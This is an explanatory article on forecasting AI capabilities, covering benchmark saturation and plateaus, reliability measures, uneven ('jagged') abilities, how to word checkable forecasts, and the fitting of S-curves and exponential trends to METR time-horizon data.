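# Predicting which AI capabilities will improve and which will plateau

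## What it means for a capability to improve or to plateau

Forecasting AI capabilities means estimating which tasks AI systems will come to do well, how soon, and which they will continue to do badly. Anyone deciding whether to buy an AI system or wait for a better one relies on such an estimate. Forecasting is difficult largely because AI systems improve at some tasks before others. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof while working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day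 later (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), published the same month, shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Models from more than one leading company failed to give the correct answer, which is four.

A model is a trained program, a very large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a question or a picture, into an output, such as an answer. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, so the models that qualify change every few months. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. For example, Humanity's First Exam is a benchmark with 544 questions.

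People often use a model inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A model working in such a loop is usually called an agent. This matters for prediction because a better scaffold can raise a score without a new model. For example, a model that miscounts the letters in a word may count them correctly once it can run a few lines of code. Kelly and colleagues tested models without tools so that the scores would reflect the models alone, but the settings still affected the scores substantially. Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, went from 8.0% to 44.7% on the exam's strictest measure when it could reason at length before answering.

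### Level, rate and ceiling

The level of a capability is how good a system is at it now, the rate is how fast it is improving, and the ceiling is the score at which improvement would stop. A low level is easy to mistake for a low rate. Agents once completed roughly 12% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. It was fair to say then that AI was bad at using a computer, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a later score of 66.3%, within six percentage points of human performance.

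The questions in Humanity's First Exam come in groups of four close variants. Claude Fable 5.1 answered every variant correctly on every try in 30.5% of the picture-reading groups, and its successor, Fable 5.2, did so in 62.4%. On the mathematical and symbolic groups, the share rose from 70.8% to 83.3%. The gain was about 32 points on picture reading, where the older model was much weaker, and about 12 points on mathematical and symbolic questions, where it was already good. With only 51 groups of the first kind and 40 of the second, the smaller gain could be chance, but the larger one is hard to explain that way.

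Comparisons like this one can mislead when the older model's answers were used to select the questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model on a panel from the first half of 2026 failed it. This lowers the panel's own scores and makes the next generation's improvement look larger than it is. Both Fable models came out after the team had finished collecting questions, so the selection didn't directly affect either score.

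Ceilings also make rates of improvement harder to compare. A score of 83% can rise by at most 17 points, while a score of 30% can rise by 70, so a rate in percentage points will nearly always favor the weaker skill. The real ceiling may also be below 100%. If one in twenty answers in a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a perfect system will score only about 95%.

### What people call a plateau

A plateau is a long stretch in which a stated measure of a capability stops or nearly stops rising across new models, whatever the cause. Three quite different causes produce the same flat line.

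The ability itself may have stopped improving, in which case harder or differently designed tests of it should also plateau. But the plateau applies only to the methods in use at the time. Scores that had stalled at a low level have started rising again after developers introduced models that reason step by step or use tools.

A benchmark may saturate, meaning that top models score so high that it can no longer show progress, while the ability it measures keeps improving. This happened in competition mathematics. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind preprint, reports that by January 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Pro was scoring 14.25 out of 15 on the AIME, a 15-problem American contest for strong school students. At most three quarters of a point remained, so the AIME could not have shown the progress made between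 that score and the Riemann proof ten months later.

A capability may also plateau because developers stop trying to improve it once further gains are not worth the cost. Clear examples are hard to find, since companies seldom explain what they chose not to build. In a similar case, Meta's scores on Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote between two models' answers, went flat in early 2025 while other companies' scores kept climbing. Stanford HAI attributes Meta's plateau to a slowdown in competitive releases. The amount of text that a model accepts at once may be another example. Gemini 2.5 reached one million tokens (words or pieces of words) in March 2025 and the usual figure has stayed near there, though the cause could be either technical difficulty or cost.

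The right response to a plateau depends on its cause. If the ability itself has stopped improving, a user who needs it has to wait for a new method, which could take years. If the benchmark has saturated, models may already be good enough, and the user needs a harder test to find out. If developers have lost interest, progress can resume as soon as someone will pay for it.

They are hard to tell apart from scores alone. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic attempt, covering 60 text benchmarks. It calls a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest possible score, and stagnated when they are indistinguishable but not near that limit. Its index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models divided by the gap that chance alone would tend to produce. The index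 is close to 1 when the gap between those models is small relative to chance variation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high or very high saturation.

Some of the 29 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues count as saturated may only have stagnated. Their index measures how close together the top scores are, and it uses the best score so far in place of the benchmark's true limit, which is rarely known. On a benchmark of 400 questions where the best model scores 95% and the fifth scores 93%, the index is 0.93. If the same two models scored 32% and 30%, the index would be 0.98, although most of the benchmark's range would remain.

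The result also depends on how much weight the formula gives to the number of questions. It shrinks that number (400 questions count as 20) so that a few huge benchmarks do not dominate. With all 400 counted, the result for the 95% and 93% example falls from 0.93 to 0.24. In the paper's check, giving the number full weight left only 18.3% of the benchmarks in the same band, though their ranking barely changed. The result also describes only one point in time, and five companies that are level with one another in March can all score ten points higher by September.

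Faulty tests can also make scores level off. Akhtar and colleagues cite SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. OpenAI found that many of the tasks models failed most often had tests that rejected working solutions.

### Counting successes

Whether a capability has plateaued can depend on what counts as success. The usual measure is the single-try success rate, the share of tasks a system gets right on one attempt. The all-of-k success rate (written pass^k) is the share it gets right on all k attempts. If a system succeeds 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, the probability that it succeeds five times out of five is 0.9^5, or 59%.

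Researchers run each task a fixed number of times and calculate the rate from the results. Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times. If c of n runs are right, the all-of-k rate is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c right ones, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. A model that gets five of six right has an all-of-four rate of 5/15, or one in three.

A stricter measure can make a nearly saturated benchmark useful again. The five best models on Humanity's First Exam score between 96% and 98% on a single try, but between 80% and 92% when they must answer four variants of a question correctly four times each.

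Repeated tries are often assumed to be independent when they aren't. GPT-6.2 Astra, the top model on the exam, succeeds on 97.8% of single tries. If its tries were independent, sixteen in a row would all succeed 70% of the time, but the actual figure was 92.4%, because nearly all of its errors fall on a few questions that it gets wrong every time. Across all the models that Kelly and colleagues tested, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model failed on all six runs, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Users can learn which tasks a system always fails and avoid giving it those tasks, but they can't predict intermittent failures this way, so somebody has to check every result.

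Researchers measure performance on long tasks by time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, so a system with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes. To estimate the horizon, researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, have the system try the same tasks, fit a curve of its success against task length, and find the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

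The two probabilities give very different lengths. Suppose a system is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of work. If its 50% horizon is ten hours, its 80% horizon is about three and a quarter hours, and the length it completes 99% of the time is under nine minutes. Real systems may not follow this curve. But any system fails half the time at its headline 50% horizon, and few employers would accept that failure rate from a person.

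### Jaggedness

Jaggedness is the unevenness of an AI system's abilities, measured against what people find easy or hard. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues named the idea in 2023, in an experiment with consultants, but the robotics researcher Hans Moravec had remarked in 1988 that reasoning was much easier for machines than perception.

Kelly and colleagues measured the mismatch between what people and models find difficult by having four people attempt each of 315 candidate questions and comparing their accuracy with the models' across 19 types of task. The correlation was −0.64, so models tended to do better on the types that people found harder. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did poorly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which were among the easiest tasks for people. The team wrote every candidate question to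 make a model fail, so the strength of the correlation may not carry over to everyday questions.

Morris and colleagues propose describing each model with a profile instead of one overall score. An evaluator first picks a list of abilities, which might be cognitive (memory, reasoning), practical (coding, writing) or based on what people use AI for, and then a human reference group, either ordinary adults or experts. For each ability, the evaluator subtracts the human average from the model's score and divides by the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores vary. A result of +1 means the model scored one standard deviation above the human average. The preprint suggests capping results at 3 in either direction so that one superhuman ability does not outweigh the others. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results across the list. It is zero when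 a model gets the same result on every ability, whether above or below the human average.

The preprint works through two abilities and two generations of Google's Gemini:

| | Human average (standard deviation) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2025, out of 15) | 6.24 (3.5) | 13.20, or +1.99 | 14.25, or +2.29 |
| Visual reasoning (ARC-AGI-1) | 64.2% (22.8) | 41%, or −1.02 | 75%, or +0.47 |
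| Jaggedness index | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

Morris and colleagues read the fall in the index as Gemini becoming smoother, because visual reasoning improved more than mathematics did. This is correct but incomplete, since a perfect 15 on the AIME comes to only +2.50, which left the mathematics score almost no room to rise. The cut-off at 3 would have the same effect on any ability far above the human level. An index can therefore fall because a weak ability caught up or because a strong one neared the top of its scale. The profile is more useful here, since it at least shows which ability changed. Morris and colleagues offer these figures as an illustration and leave the measurement of full profiles to later work. They expect jaggedness to last, though they allow that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself to overcome its weaknesses.

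Unevenness also makes "AI will get better" too vague to act on, because no single trend covers every task, even within one job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents speed up the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports some of the results. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs (the long computations that produce a new model) but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (the running of finished models). A research manager who knew only that agents were improving could not tell which of these tasks to give them.

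The weakest step in a job often limits how well AI can do the whole job. Suppose an office wants AI to read figures off charts and then do calculations with them. If the AI reads correctly 60% of the time and calculates correctly 98% of the time, it gets the whole job right about 59% of the time. Perfect calculation would raise that to only 60%, while reading correctly 90% of the time would raise it to 88%. Before deciding to wait for the next model, the office needs to know how fast chart reading is improving, which it can't learn from a forecast about AI in general.

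## How to state a capability forecast so that it can be checked

A forecast about chart reading would help that office only if people could later agree on whether it had come true. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of experts whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labor, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work, the median was 2116. Even for a single milestone, rewording the question could move the answers by ten to fifteen years. Careful wording makes it possible to find out later who was right, but it won't produce consensus, because experts who share definitions and data still disagree, according to Sarma and colleagues.

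*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes instructions for an AI agent that turns rough questions into usable ones. The agent must define every relevant term, make sure some source will give the outcome on the closing date, and ask about something nobody knows yet. A capability forecast also needs details about how people will run the test, because these can determine whether the same model passes or fails.

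### What the wording has to fix

A forecast first needs to specify the tasks, including which version of a benchmark counts, because benchmarks can change. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) explains that Epoch AI revised the set in June 2026 to address errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, the hardest group, it corrected 12 problems and removed 7, which left 43. Suppose a system had solved 20 of the original 50, none of them among the 7 removed. Its score would rise from 40% to 46.5% without solving anything new, so a forecast of "at least 45%" would fail on the old version and succeed on the new one. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a question on a site where people bet play money, counts an updated version if its difficulty is comparable, but someone still has to judge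 whether it is.

Tools and scaffold can matter as much. Epoch AI gives models a tool for running code and stops any run after 30 seconds. A model will fail a problem that needs ten minutes of computation, even if it would have solved it with more time. OpenAI's tests of some early models gave different scores from Epoch AI's. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold or more computation, or tested on a different selection of problems (180, compared with Epoch AI's 290). A forecast about "the FrontierMath score" could therefore be right by one organization's figures and wrong by the other's.

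Most systems also solve more tasks with a larger budget, which lets them reason for longer or make several attempts and choose the best. If a system solves 60% of tasks at $2 each and 80% at $200 each, a forecast that it will solve at least 75% is right with no spending limit and wrong with a limit of $10 per task.

The choice of success threshold can determine whether a forecast is true, even when everyone accepts the data. METR, an organization that measures time horizons, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on software tasks in August 2025. *tdko's Shortform* gives the time horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The claim "AI can do one-hour software tasks" was therefore true that month at the 50% threshold but false at 80%. Someone betting on Manifold's *Will the METR long-horizons have a >6 month doubling time* had to ask the question's creator which threshold applied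 and what calculation would decide the result.

A forecast should also specify which models count. If a company's internal model passes a test in November but doesn't go on sale until March, a forecast that a model will pass by December is correct only if unreleased models count. Tying the forecast to a product name can also cause problems, because companies rename and skip products. On Manifold's question *Will Claude 3.5 Opus have a higher Chat Arena Elo than GPT-5*, the creator had to rule that later models, such as Opus 4, would not count.

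A forecast's deadline can be ambiguous because a capability can exist before anyone demonstrates it. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* had a deadline of the end of 2025, and people disagreed about what had to happen by then. One participant thought it fair to test a new model on the most recent olympiad, as long as the model had not seen the questions. Suppose a developer finished a model in December 2025, first gave it the problems in February 2026, and it earned a gold-medal score. The answer would be yes only if the deadline applied to the ability rather than the result.

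Finally, someone has to decide the outcome, and two honest judges can disagree about the same results. Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community* was still getting rule clarifications after betting had begun, and it stated that the result might rest on personal judgment. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* left much less to judgment by specifying a public leaderboard, a time (about 5 p.m. Eastern on 14 November 2025) and two tie-breakers. When the leaderboard's website changed its layout, the organizers added a note on which ranking to use.

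### A worked example: rebooking business travel

"AI will get better at rebooking business travel" is a prediction that almost nothing could refute. A company that wants to know when it can hand this work over could write the following instead:

> By 31 December 2027, a business will be able to buy an AI system that correctly completes at least 180 of 200 rebooking requests on all five tries, at an average cost of no more than $3 per try.

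The 200 requests are a random sample of those the company's travel desk handled in 2026. Each one runs in a simulated booking system that holds the flights, fares and hotel rooms available when the request came in. The system resets after every try so that each try starts with the same seats and prices, which would change between tries on a live site.

The AI system can search, book and cancel, and it can read the traveler's calendar and the company's travel policy. It may ask the traveler questions, which a script answers from the original file. Nobody else may help it, and its developers cannot see the requests beforehand.

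An attempt is correct if the new itinerary gets the traveler there on time, follows the policy and costs at most 10% more than the cheapest option that does both. The system must also cancel the old booking. These conditions allow several right answers because good travel clerks often choose different flights.

An outside auditor runs the test in January 2028 on systems that were on sale by the deadline. Two clerks check the results, and the auditor settles any disagreement. If nobody runs the test, the forecast is void rather than wrong. The forecaster then assigns the forecast a probability, such as 40%.

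To meet the bar, a system would need a single-try success rate of 97.9% if the requests were equally hard and the tries independent, but 90% would be enough if its failures always fell on the same 20 requests. The result also depends partly on which requests are sampled. A system that would get 92% of all such requests right on all five tries would still miss the bar of 180 about one time in eight.

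A looser version of this forecast is "by the end of 2027, an AI agent will rebook a business trip without human help." A single success would satisfy it, even on a trip chosen by the agent's seller, after any number of failures and at any cost. Agents already complete most of the ordinary computer tasks in OSWorld, so this version may already have come true.

"By the end of 2027, AI will handle most rebooking requests correctly" is an easier forecast to meet, although it sounds more demanding. On the same 200 requests, it requires only 101 successes on a single try, with no spending limit. A system that succeeds half the time, independently on each try, gets all five tries right on about 3% of requests, or six of the 200. If its failure rate then halved every year, it would take about four and a half years to go from 50% to 97.9%. During that time, a seller could truthfully advertise that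 AI handles most rebookings, even though the travel desk still had to check each one.

### How forecasters describe capabilities

Few published forecasts are this specific, partly because forecasters want to cover far more than one office's work. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, rates AI on nine capabilities, including language, problem solving and vision, each on a scale from 1 to 5 where 5 is roughly human level. In the ratings it finalized in November 2024, the best systems scored 2 or 3 on all nine. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* leaves models that reason step by step to the next edition, so the ratings are well out of date.

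Each level on the OECD's scales is a written description of what a system at that level can do. For problem solving, level 3 covers word problems in everyday language. Level 5 covers complex problems that cut across science, law and medicine, but it also includes forming long-term relationships and detecting bullying, so a model could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still not reach level 5. Even in 2024 the raters found language models hard to place, because they could understand problems written in ordinary language, a level 3 ability, but the kinds of problems they could handle were closer to level 1. On social interaction, GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO are both at level 2, although the robot has a body and the chatbot is better at social problem solving. Whether a forecast such as "AI will reach level 4 in problem solving by 2028" counted as correct would therefore depend heavily on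 how the raters weighed one strength against another.

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper, uses these scales in four scenarios. It also gives time horizons at 50% success, which are easier to check. The table shows some of its figures for mid-2030.

| | Progress stalls | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates |
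|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption about time horizons | Twice the 2025 level, then flat | Each doubling takes 30% longer | Doubling continues at the current rate | Each doubling comes 10% faster |
| Software engineering | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | Over a month |
| Using a computer | 3 minutes | 3 hours | Over a month | Over a month |
| Driving without intervention | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day | 1 day |
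| Problem solving (1 to 5) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Robotic intelligence (1 to 5) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Hobbs and colleagues call the scenarios plausible futures and decline to give them probabilities, so no outcome could prove the paper wrong. The experts they consulted mostly expected something between slowing and continuing progress, but considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Someone could turn the software row into a forecast that can be checked by specifying a test, a scaffold, a spending limit and how to classify a result of ten days. Different rows might also match different scenarios. The main scenarios assume that capabilities keep improving at roughly their present relative speeds, but the paper adds variants in which they don't, such as "Digital-Only AI," where digital skills keep improving and physical skills fall behind.

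The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, took a different approach. Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, in *Understanding AI Trajectories*, looked for what stood between the AI of September 2025 and systems that could automate most mental work, and identified eight indicators of progress. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* summarizes the report and pairs limitations with evidence that would show AI overcoming them:

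| Limitation | Evidence of progress |
|---|---|
| Tasks whose results are hard to verify | Official wins in contests that a computer can't grade, such as essay prizes |
| Tasks that take people a long time | Longer time horizons, in software and beyond it |
| Complex environments | Success in field tests, such as running a vending machine |
| Reliability | Better scores on tests for invented facts and on long chains of reasoning |
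| Adaptability | Models that adjust themselves to new examples, in real use as well as in laboratories |
| Original insight | More AI hypotheses that hold up, and AI-written papers in top journals |

This list is closer to a forecast than a five-level scale is, because it gives people signs to watch for. But most of the entries have no threshold or date. One essay prize would be weak evidence of skill if AI systems had entered five hundred contests, and the scientist who chose the question could deserve much of the credit for a paper in a top journal. The vending machine entry is the easiest to complete. The machine that Claude ran in Anthropic's experiment did not make a profit, so a first draft could be "makes a profit over six months, without human help". The report also drew largely on experts who think that enlarging today's language models could be enough to automate most mental work.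 People who think a new method is needed might have chosen other signs.

*Will AI capabilities plateau with the next generation* (2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, opened in May 2024 and was scheduled to resolve on 1 September 2025. It collected separate forecasts for three models that did not yet exist, and lists probabilities of 3% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 8.5% each for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2 Ultra. The models and the date are clear, so the hard part is defining "plateau." GPT-5's 50% time horizon was 25% longer than that of Grok 4, the previous record holder, and 49% longer than that of OpenAI's own o3. Its gain over GPT-4, from 2023, was far larger. Two forecasters who expected the same model could therefore give very different probabilities if one took "plateau" to mean "no big jump over the best existing model" and the other took it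 to mean "no big jump over GPT-4."

### Narrow questions and broad ones

Replacing "plateau" with a number can make a forecast easier to check, but the number may not measure whether AI has improved. Manifold's *Will the highest-scoring LLM on Dec 31, 2026 show <10% improvement* compares the best average score on five fixed benchmarks at the end of 2026 with the best a year earlier. Its description mentions a model that already scored 90.2% on one of the five. If the average started that high, a gain of ten percentage points would require a score of 100.2%, and a relative gain of 10% would require 99.2%. The answer would be "under 10%" almost regardless of how much AI improved, because the benchmarks would already be saturated.

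Manifold's *Will GPT5 show clear signs of diminishing returns* is much closer to what people wanted to know. Its creator decided that ambiguous evidence would count as a no. That rule prevents a deadlock but makes the odds hard to interpret, because someone who firmly believed in diminishing returns but expected the evidence to be ambiguous should have bet on no. Another Manifold question, about the best AI model, used two standards. To win before the end of the year, a model had to be so obviously better that it took a large part of ChatGPT's market share. At the end of the year, being the best was enough, and popularity would only break ties.

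FutureSearch's *By what date will OpenAI release a model* shows that a definition can be easy to check and still miss what the forecaster wants to measure. The forecasting company wanted to know when OpenAI would release a "step change," which it defined as a model that leads on more than half of the major benchmarks at once for at least four weeks. Anyone with a list of the major benchmarks can check that. But a model that led every benchmark by half a point for four weeks would qualify, while a much larger advance would not if a competitor matched it after three weeks.

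The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes its slowest path in broad terms, as one where AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks. Most readers will know roughly what this means, and it is closer to what a minister needs than any benchmark score. But whether the share is 40% or 60% depends on how someone divides work into tasks, since rebooking a trip could count as one task or a dozen.

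The trade-off is less severe for someone forecasting their own work. The travel test is narrow enough to settle, and because it uses the company's own requests, it is still close to what the company cares about. However, somebody has to build the simulated booking system and write down what counts as correct. The test can also become outdated. If the company opens an office in Brazil in 2027, requests from 2026 won't represent a large part of its travel.

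### Forecasting several measures together

Forecasting several measures of the same capability makes it less likely that one bad measure will spoil the answer. Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks* covered four benchmarks up to September 2026. Metaculus annulled the FrontierMath Tier 4 question, possibly because Epoch AI had revised the test in June, but the other three still produced results, including 91% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and 87.4% on OSWorld Verified, a version of the computer-use test. Sarma and colleagues recommend such cross-checking for AI in general, arguing that several imperfect signals together are worth more than any single definitive one.

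Using several measures can also show why a forecast failed. The travel company could forecast the single-try success rate on its 200 requests, the all-of-five rate, and the share of live rebookings that clerks accept without changes during a month's trial. If the single-try rate were high and the all-of-five rate low, the system would be able to handle the requests, but not consistently. If both were high and clerks still corrected a third of the live bookings, the test would probably be at fault. A single measure can also stay flat while the useful ability changes. For example, a forecast that context windows would stay near one million tokens could come true while models became far better at using the text they were given.

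The company should decide in advance how the measures combine, or in 2028 people will point to whichever one suits them. Requiring all of them makes the forecast much stricter. If each of three measures had a 70% chance of reaching its target and they were independent, the chance that all three did would be 34%. In practice a better model tends to raise all of them, which moves the figure toward 70%, though it could be as low as 10% if success on one tended to go with failure on another. It is simpler to publish a probability for each measure and say which one will decide the purchase. For the travel desk, that is the all-of-five rate, because it determines how many bookings a clerk still has to check.

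## Extrapolating capability trends from benchmark scores

To estimate the chance that an AI capability will improve, most forecasters start from a trend. They collect the benchmark scores of past models, draw a curve through them and extend it into the future. This requires no theory of why AI improves, but several curves can fit the same past scores and then diverge soon afterward.

### How to fit a trend

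The forecaster first chooses what to plot scores against, usually each model's release date or its training compute (the number of calculations used to train it). Compute is closer to a cause of improvement, but companies have stopped publishing it for most frontier models, while release dates are nearly always public. Newer models tend to have more compute and better training methods, so a forecast from dates assumes that both trends will continue at about the same pace.

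Forecasters also have to decide which models to include. Those predicting the best score at a future date normally keep only the models that scored higher than every earlier one.

The choice of curve depends on the measure. A percentage score can't exceed 100%, so forecasters usually fit an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. A time horizon has no maximum, and if its logarithm rises in a straight line, the horizon doubles at regular intervals. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, which is a thirteenfold increase every two years.

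Finally, the forecaster tests the curve on models that were not used to fit it. A close fit to old scores proves little, because a curve with enough adjustable parameters can pass near almost any set of points. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests eight curves this way on four measures of progress. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the models released up to a given date, measured its errors on models released in the next six months, then added one more model and repeated the process.

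Two straight lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) and one for all other models, best predicted three of the four measures: a general index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. A single straight line best predicted the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to write a working program without outside tools and showed no sign of acceleration. Several accelerating curves fit the first three measures nearly as well as the two lines did, so Epoch AI could not settle on an exact rate. Forecasters also could not have drawn the line for reasoning models before the first such model came out in September 2024.

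The vertical scale can also distort a trend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analyzed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result means that doubling the horizon doesn't always represent the same gain in ability.

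Estimates of growth rates are more robust than estimates of levels. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times behind METR's figures. Such errors could make individual horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not affect the doubling time. The estimated doubling time would be biased if the people METR timed on harder tasks were more skilled than those it timed on easier ones, and the available data could not rule this out.

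### Why early scores cannot reveal a ceiling

The most common S-curve is the logistic curve:

score = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here t is time, L is the ceiling, k sets how steeply the curve rises, and m is the turning point, when the score is growing fastest and equals half of L.

Suppose the best models score 5%, 13% and 30% on a benchmark in three successive years. A forecaster can assume a ceiling L and convert each score y to ln(y/(L − y)), which turns the S-curve into a straight line. The forecaster then fits a line to the converted scores. The table shows the results for ceilings of 100% and 60%.

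| Year | Actual score | Curve with a 100% ceiling | Curve with a 60% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 13% | 13.0% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 30% | 30.0% | 29.6% |
| 4 | | 55% | 46% |
| 5 | | 78% | 55% |
| 6 | | 91% | 58% |

Both curves match the three known scores to within a point. If the benchmark has 200 questions, a score of 13% has a standard error of 2.4 points, so the scores give no reason to prefer either curve. Reducing that error to 0.3 points would take more than 12,000 questions. Yet by the sixth year, the system nearly always succeeds under one curve and fails two times in five under the other.

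The fourth score would help a great deal in choosing between the two forecasts, which differ by nine points that year. But growth on the curve with the 60% ceiling starts to slow in year 3, so if that curve is right, the slowdown would have begun a year before the fourth score.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why early scores on an S-curve, or sigmoid, provide a lot of information about its growth constant, k, but very little about its ceiling, L. On a logistic curve, the score grows at a rate of k × score × (1 − score/L). When the score is 5%, the last factor is 0.95 for a ceiling of 100% and 0.92 for a ceiling of 60%, and a slightly different k can make up for the difference. At a score of 55%, the factors are much further apart, at 0.45 and 0.08.

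Real progress may not follow a logistic curve either. Sandberg and colleagues construct S-curves that grow exponentially until they reach half their ceiling, then slow. Such curves with different ceilings are identical at first, so a forecaster could not tell them apart even with unlimited perfect early measurements.

They also simulated an epidemic and repeatedly fitted a logistic curve to the case numbers as it spread. Until the epidemic reached its real turning point, the estimated turning point kept moving later along with the date of the forecast. Forecasters of oil production have had similar trouble. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and others have kept predicting an imminent peak while production has kept rising. An S-curve fitted to growing data is therefore weak evidence of a slowdown when it puts the turning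 point close to today, because such fits tend to do so whether or not growth is slowing.

Evidence other than the scores, such as the share of errors in a benchmark's answer key, can narrow the range of plausible ceilings. Without such evidence, it is more honest to publish a forecast for each ceiling, with its probability, than to average them. Averaging the two curves in the table would give about 75% for the sixth year, which matches neither curve.

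### The S-curve with a turning point in June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic S-curve to the 50% time horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They put the turning point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published, whereas METR had argued that any turning point lay far in the future. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the turning point, and the best models released around that date had horizons of 1.5 to 2 hours, so the fitted curve implies a ceiling of roughly three to four hours.

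The S-curve fitted past data well, with a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is biased toward their curve, because they fitted it to minimize errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimized errors in the horizon's logarithm. They also had too few models to hold some back for a test. They said their aim was to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, and they did not present the curve as a rigorous forecast.

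In a second model, they treated the time horizon as the product of two abilities, one from the base model and one from training it to reason, each following its own S-curve. The base ability reached its inflection point in November 2024, and they projected that the reasoning ability would reach its own in June 2026. They prove that a product of several S-curves, each starting later than the last, can look exponential for as long as new ones keep being added. On this view, the exponential trend came from a series of separate breakthroughs and would end when the breakthroughs stopped. This model's forecast stayed close to METR's until about July 2026 and then leveled off.

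Newer models soon exceeded the simple S-curve's ceiling. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives time horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander ranks the S-curve paper first in a "hall of fame" of S-curves declared too early, ahead of repeated forecasts that solar power would soon level off. METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026 and later issued a correction that shortened recent horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026), but neither change is nearly large enough to reduce 12 hours to four. In November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

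The two-part model is harder to judge because it predicts a plateau only if no new breakthrough arrives, and Ge and colleagues give no test for what counts as one. If horizons keep growing through 2027, a defender of the model can say that a breakthrough must have occurred.

The failure of one S-curve doesn't show that the exponential trend will last. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* describes fitting several shapes to the time-horizon results, including a straight line, accelerating curves and a curve with a ceiling. The fits gave little reason to choose one shape over another, although their forecasts differed greatly.

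Alexander proposes a default for people who don't trust any detailed model of AI progress. If a trend has lasted T years, the chance that it lasts at least another x years is T/(T + x). Counting from 2019, the trend was seven years old, so the chance that it would end within two years was 2/9, or 22%. The answer depends heavily on the starting date. Someone who thinks reasoning models began a new trend in September 2024 would have put that chance at about 55%.

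### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

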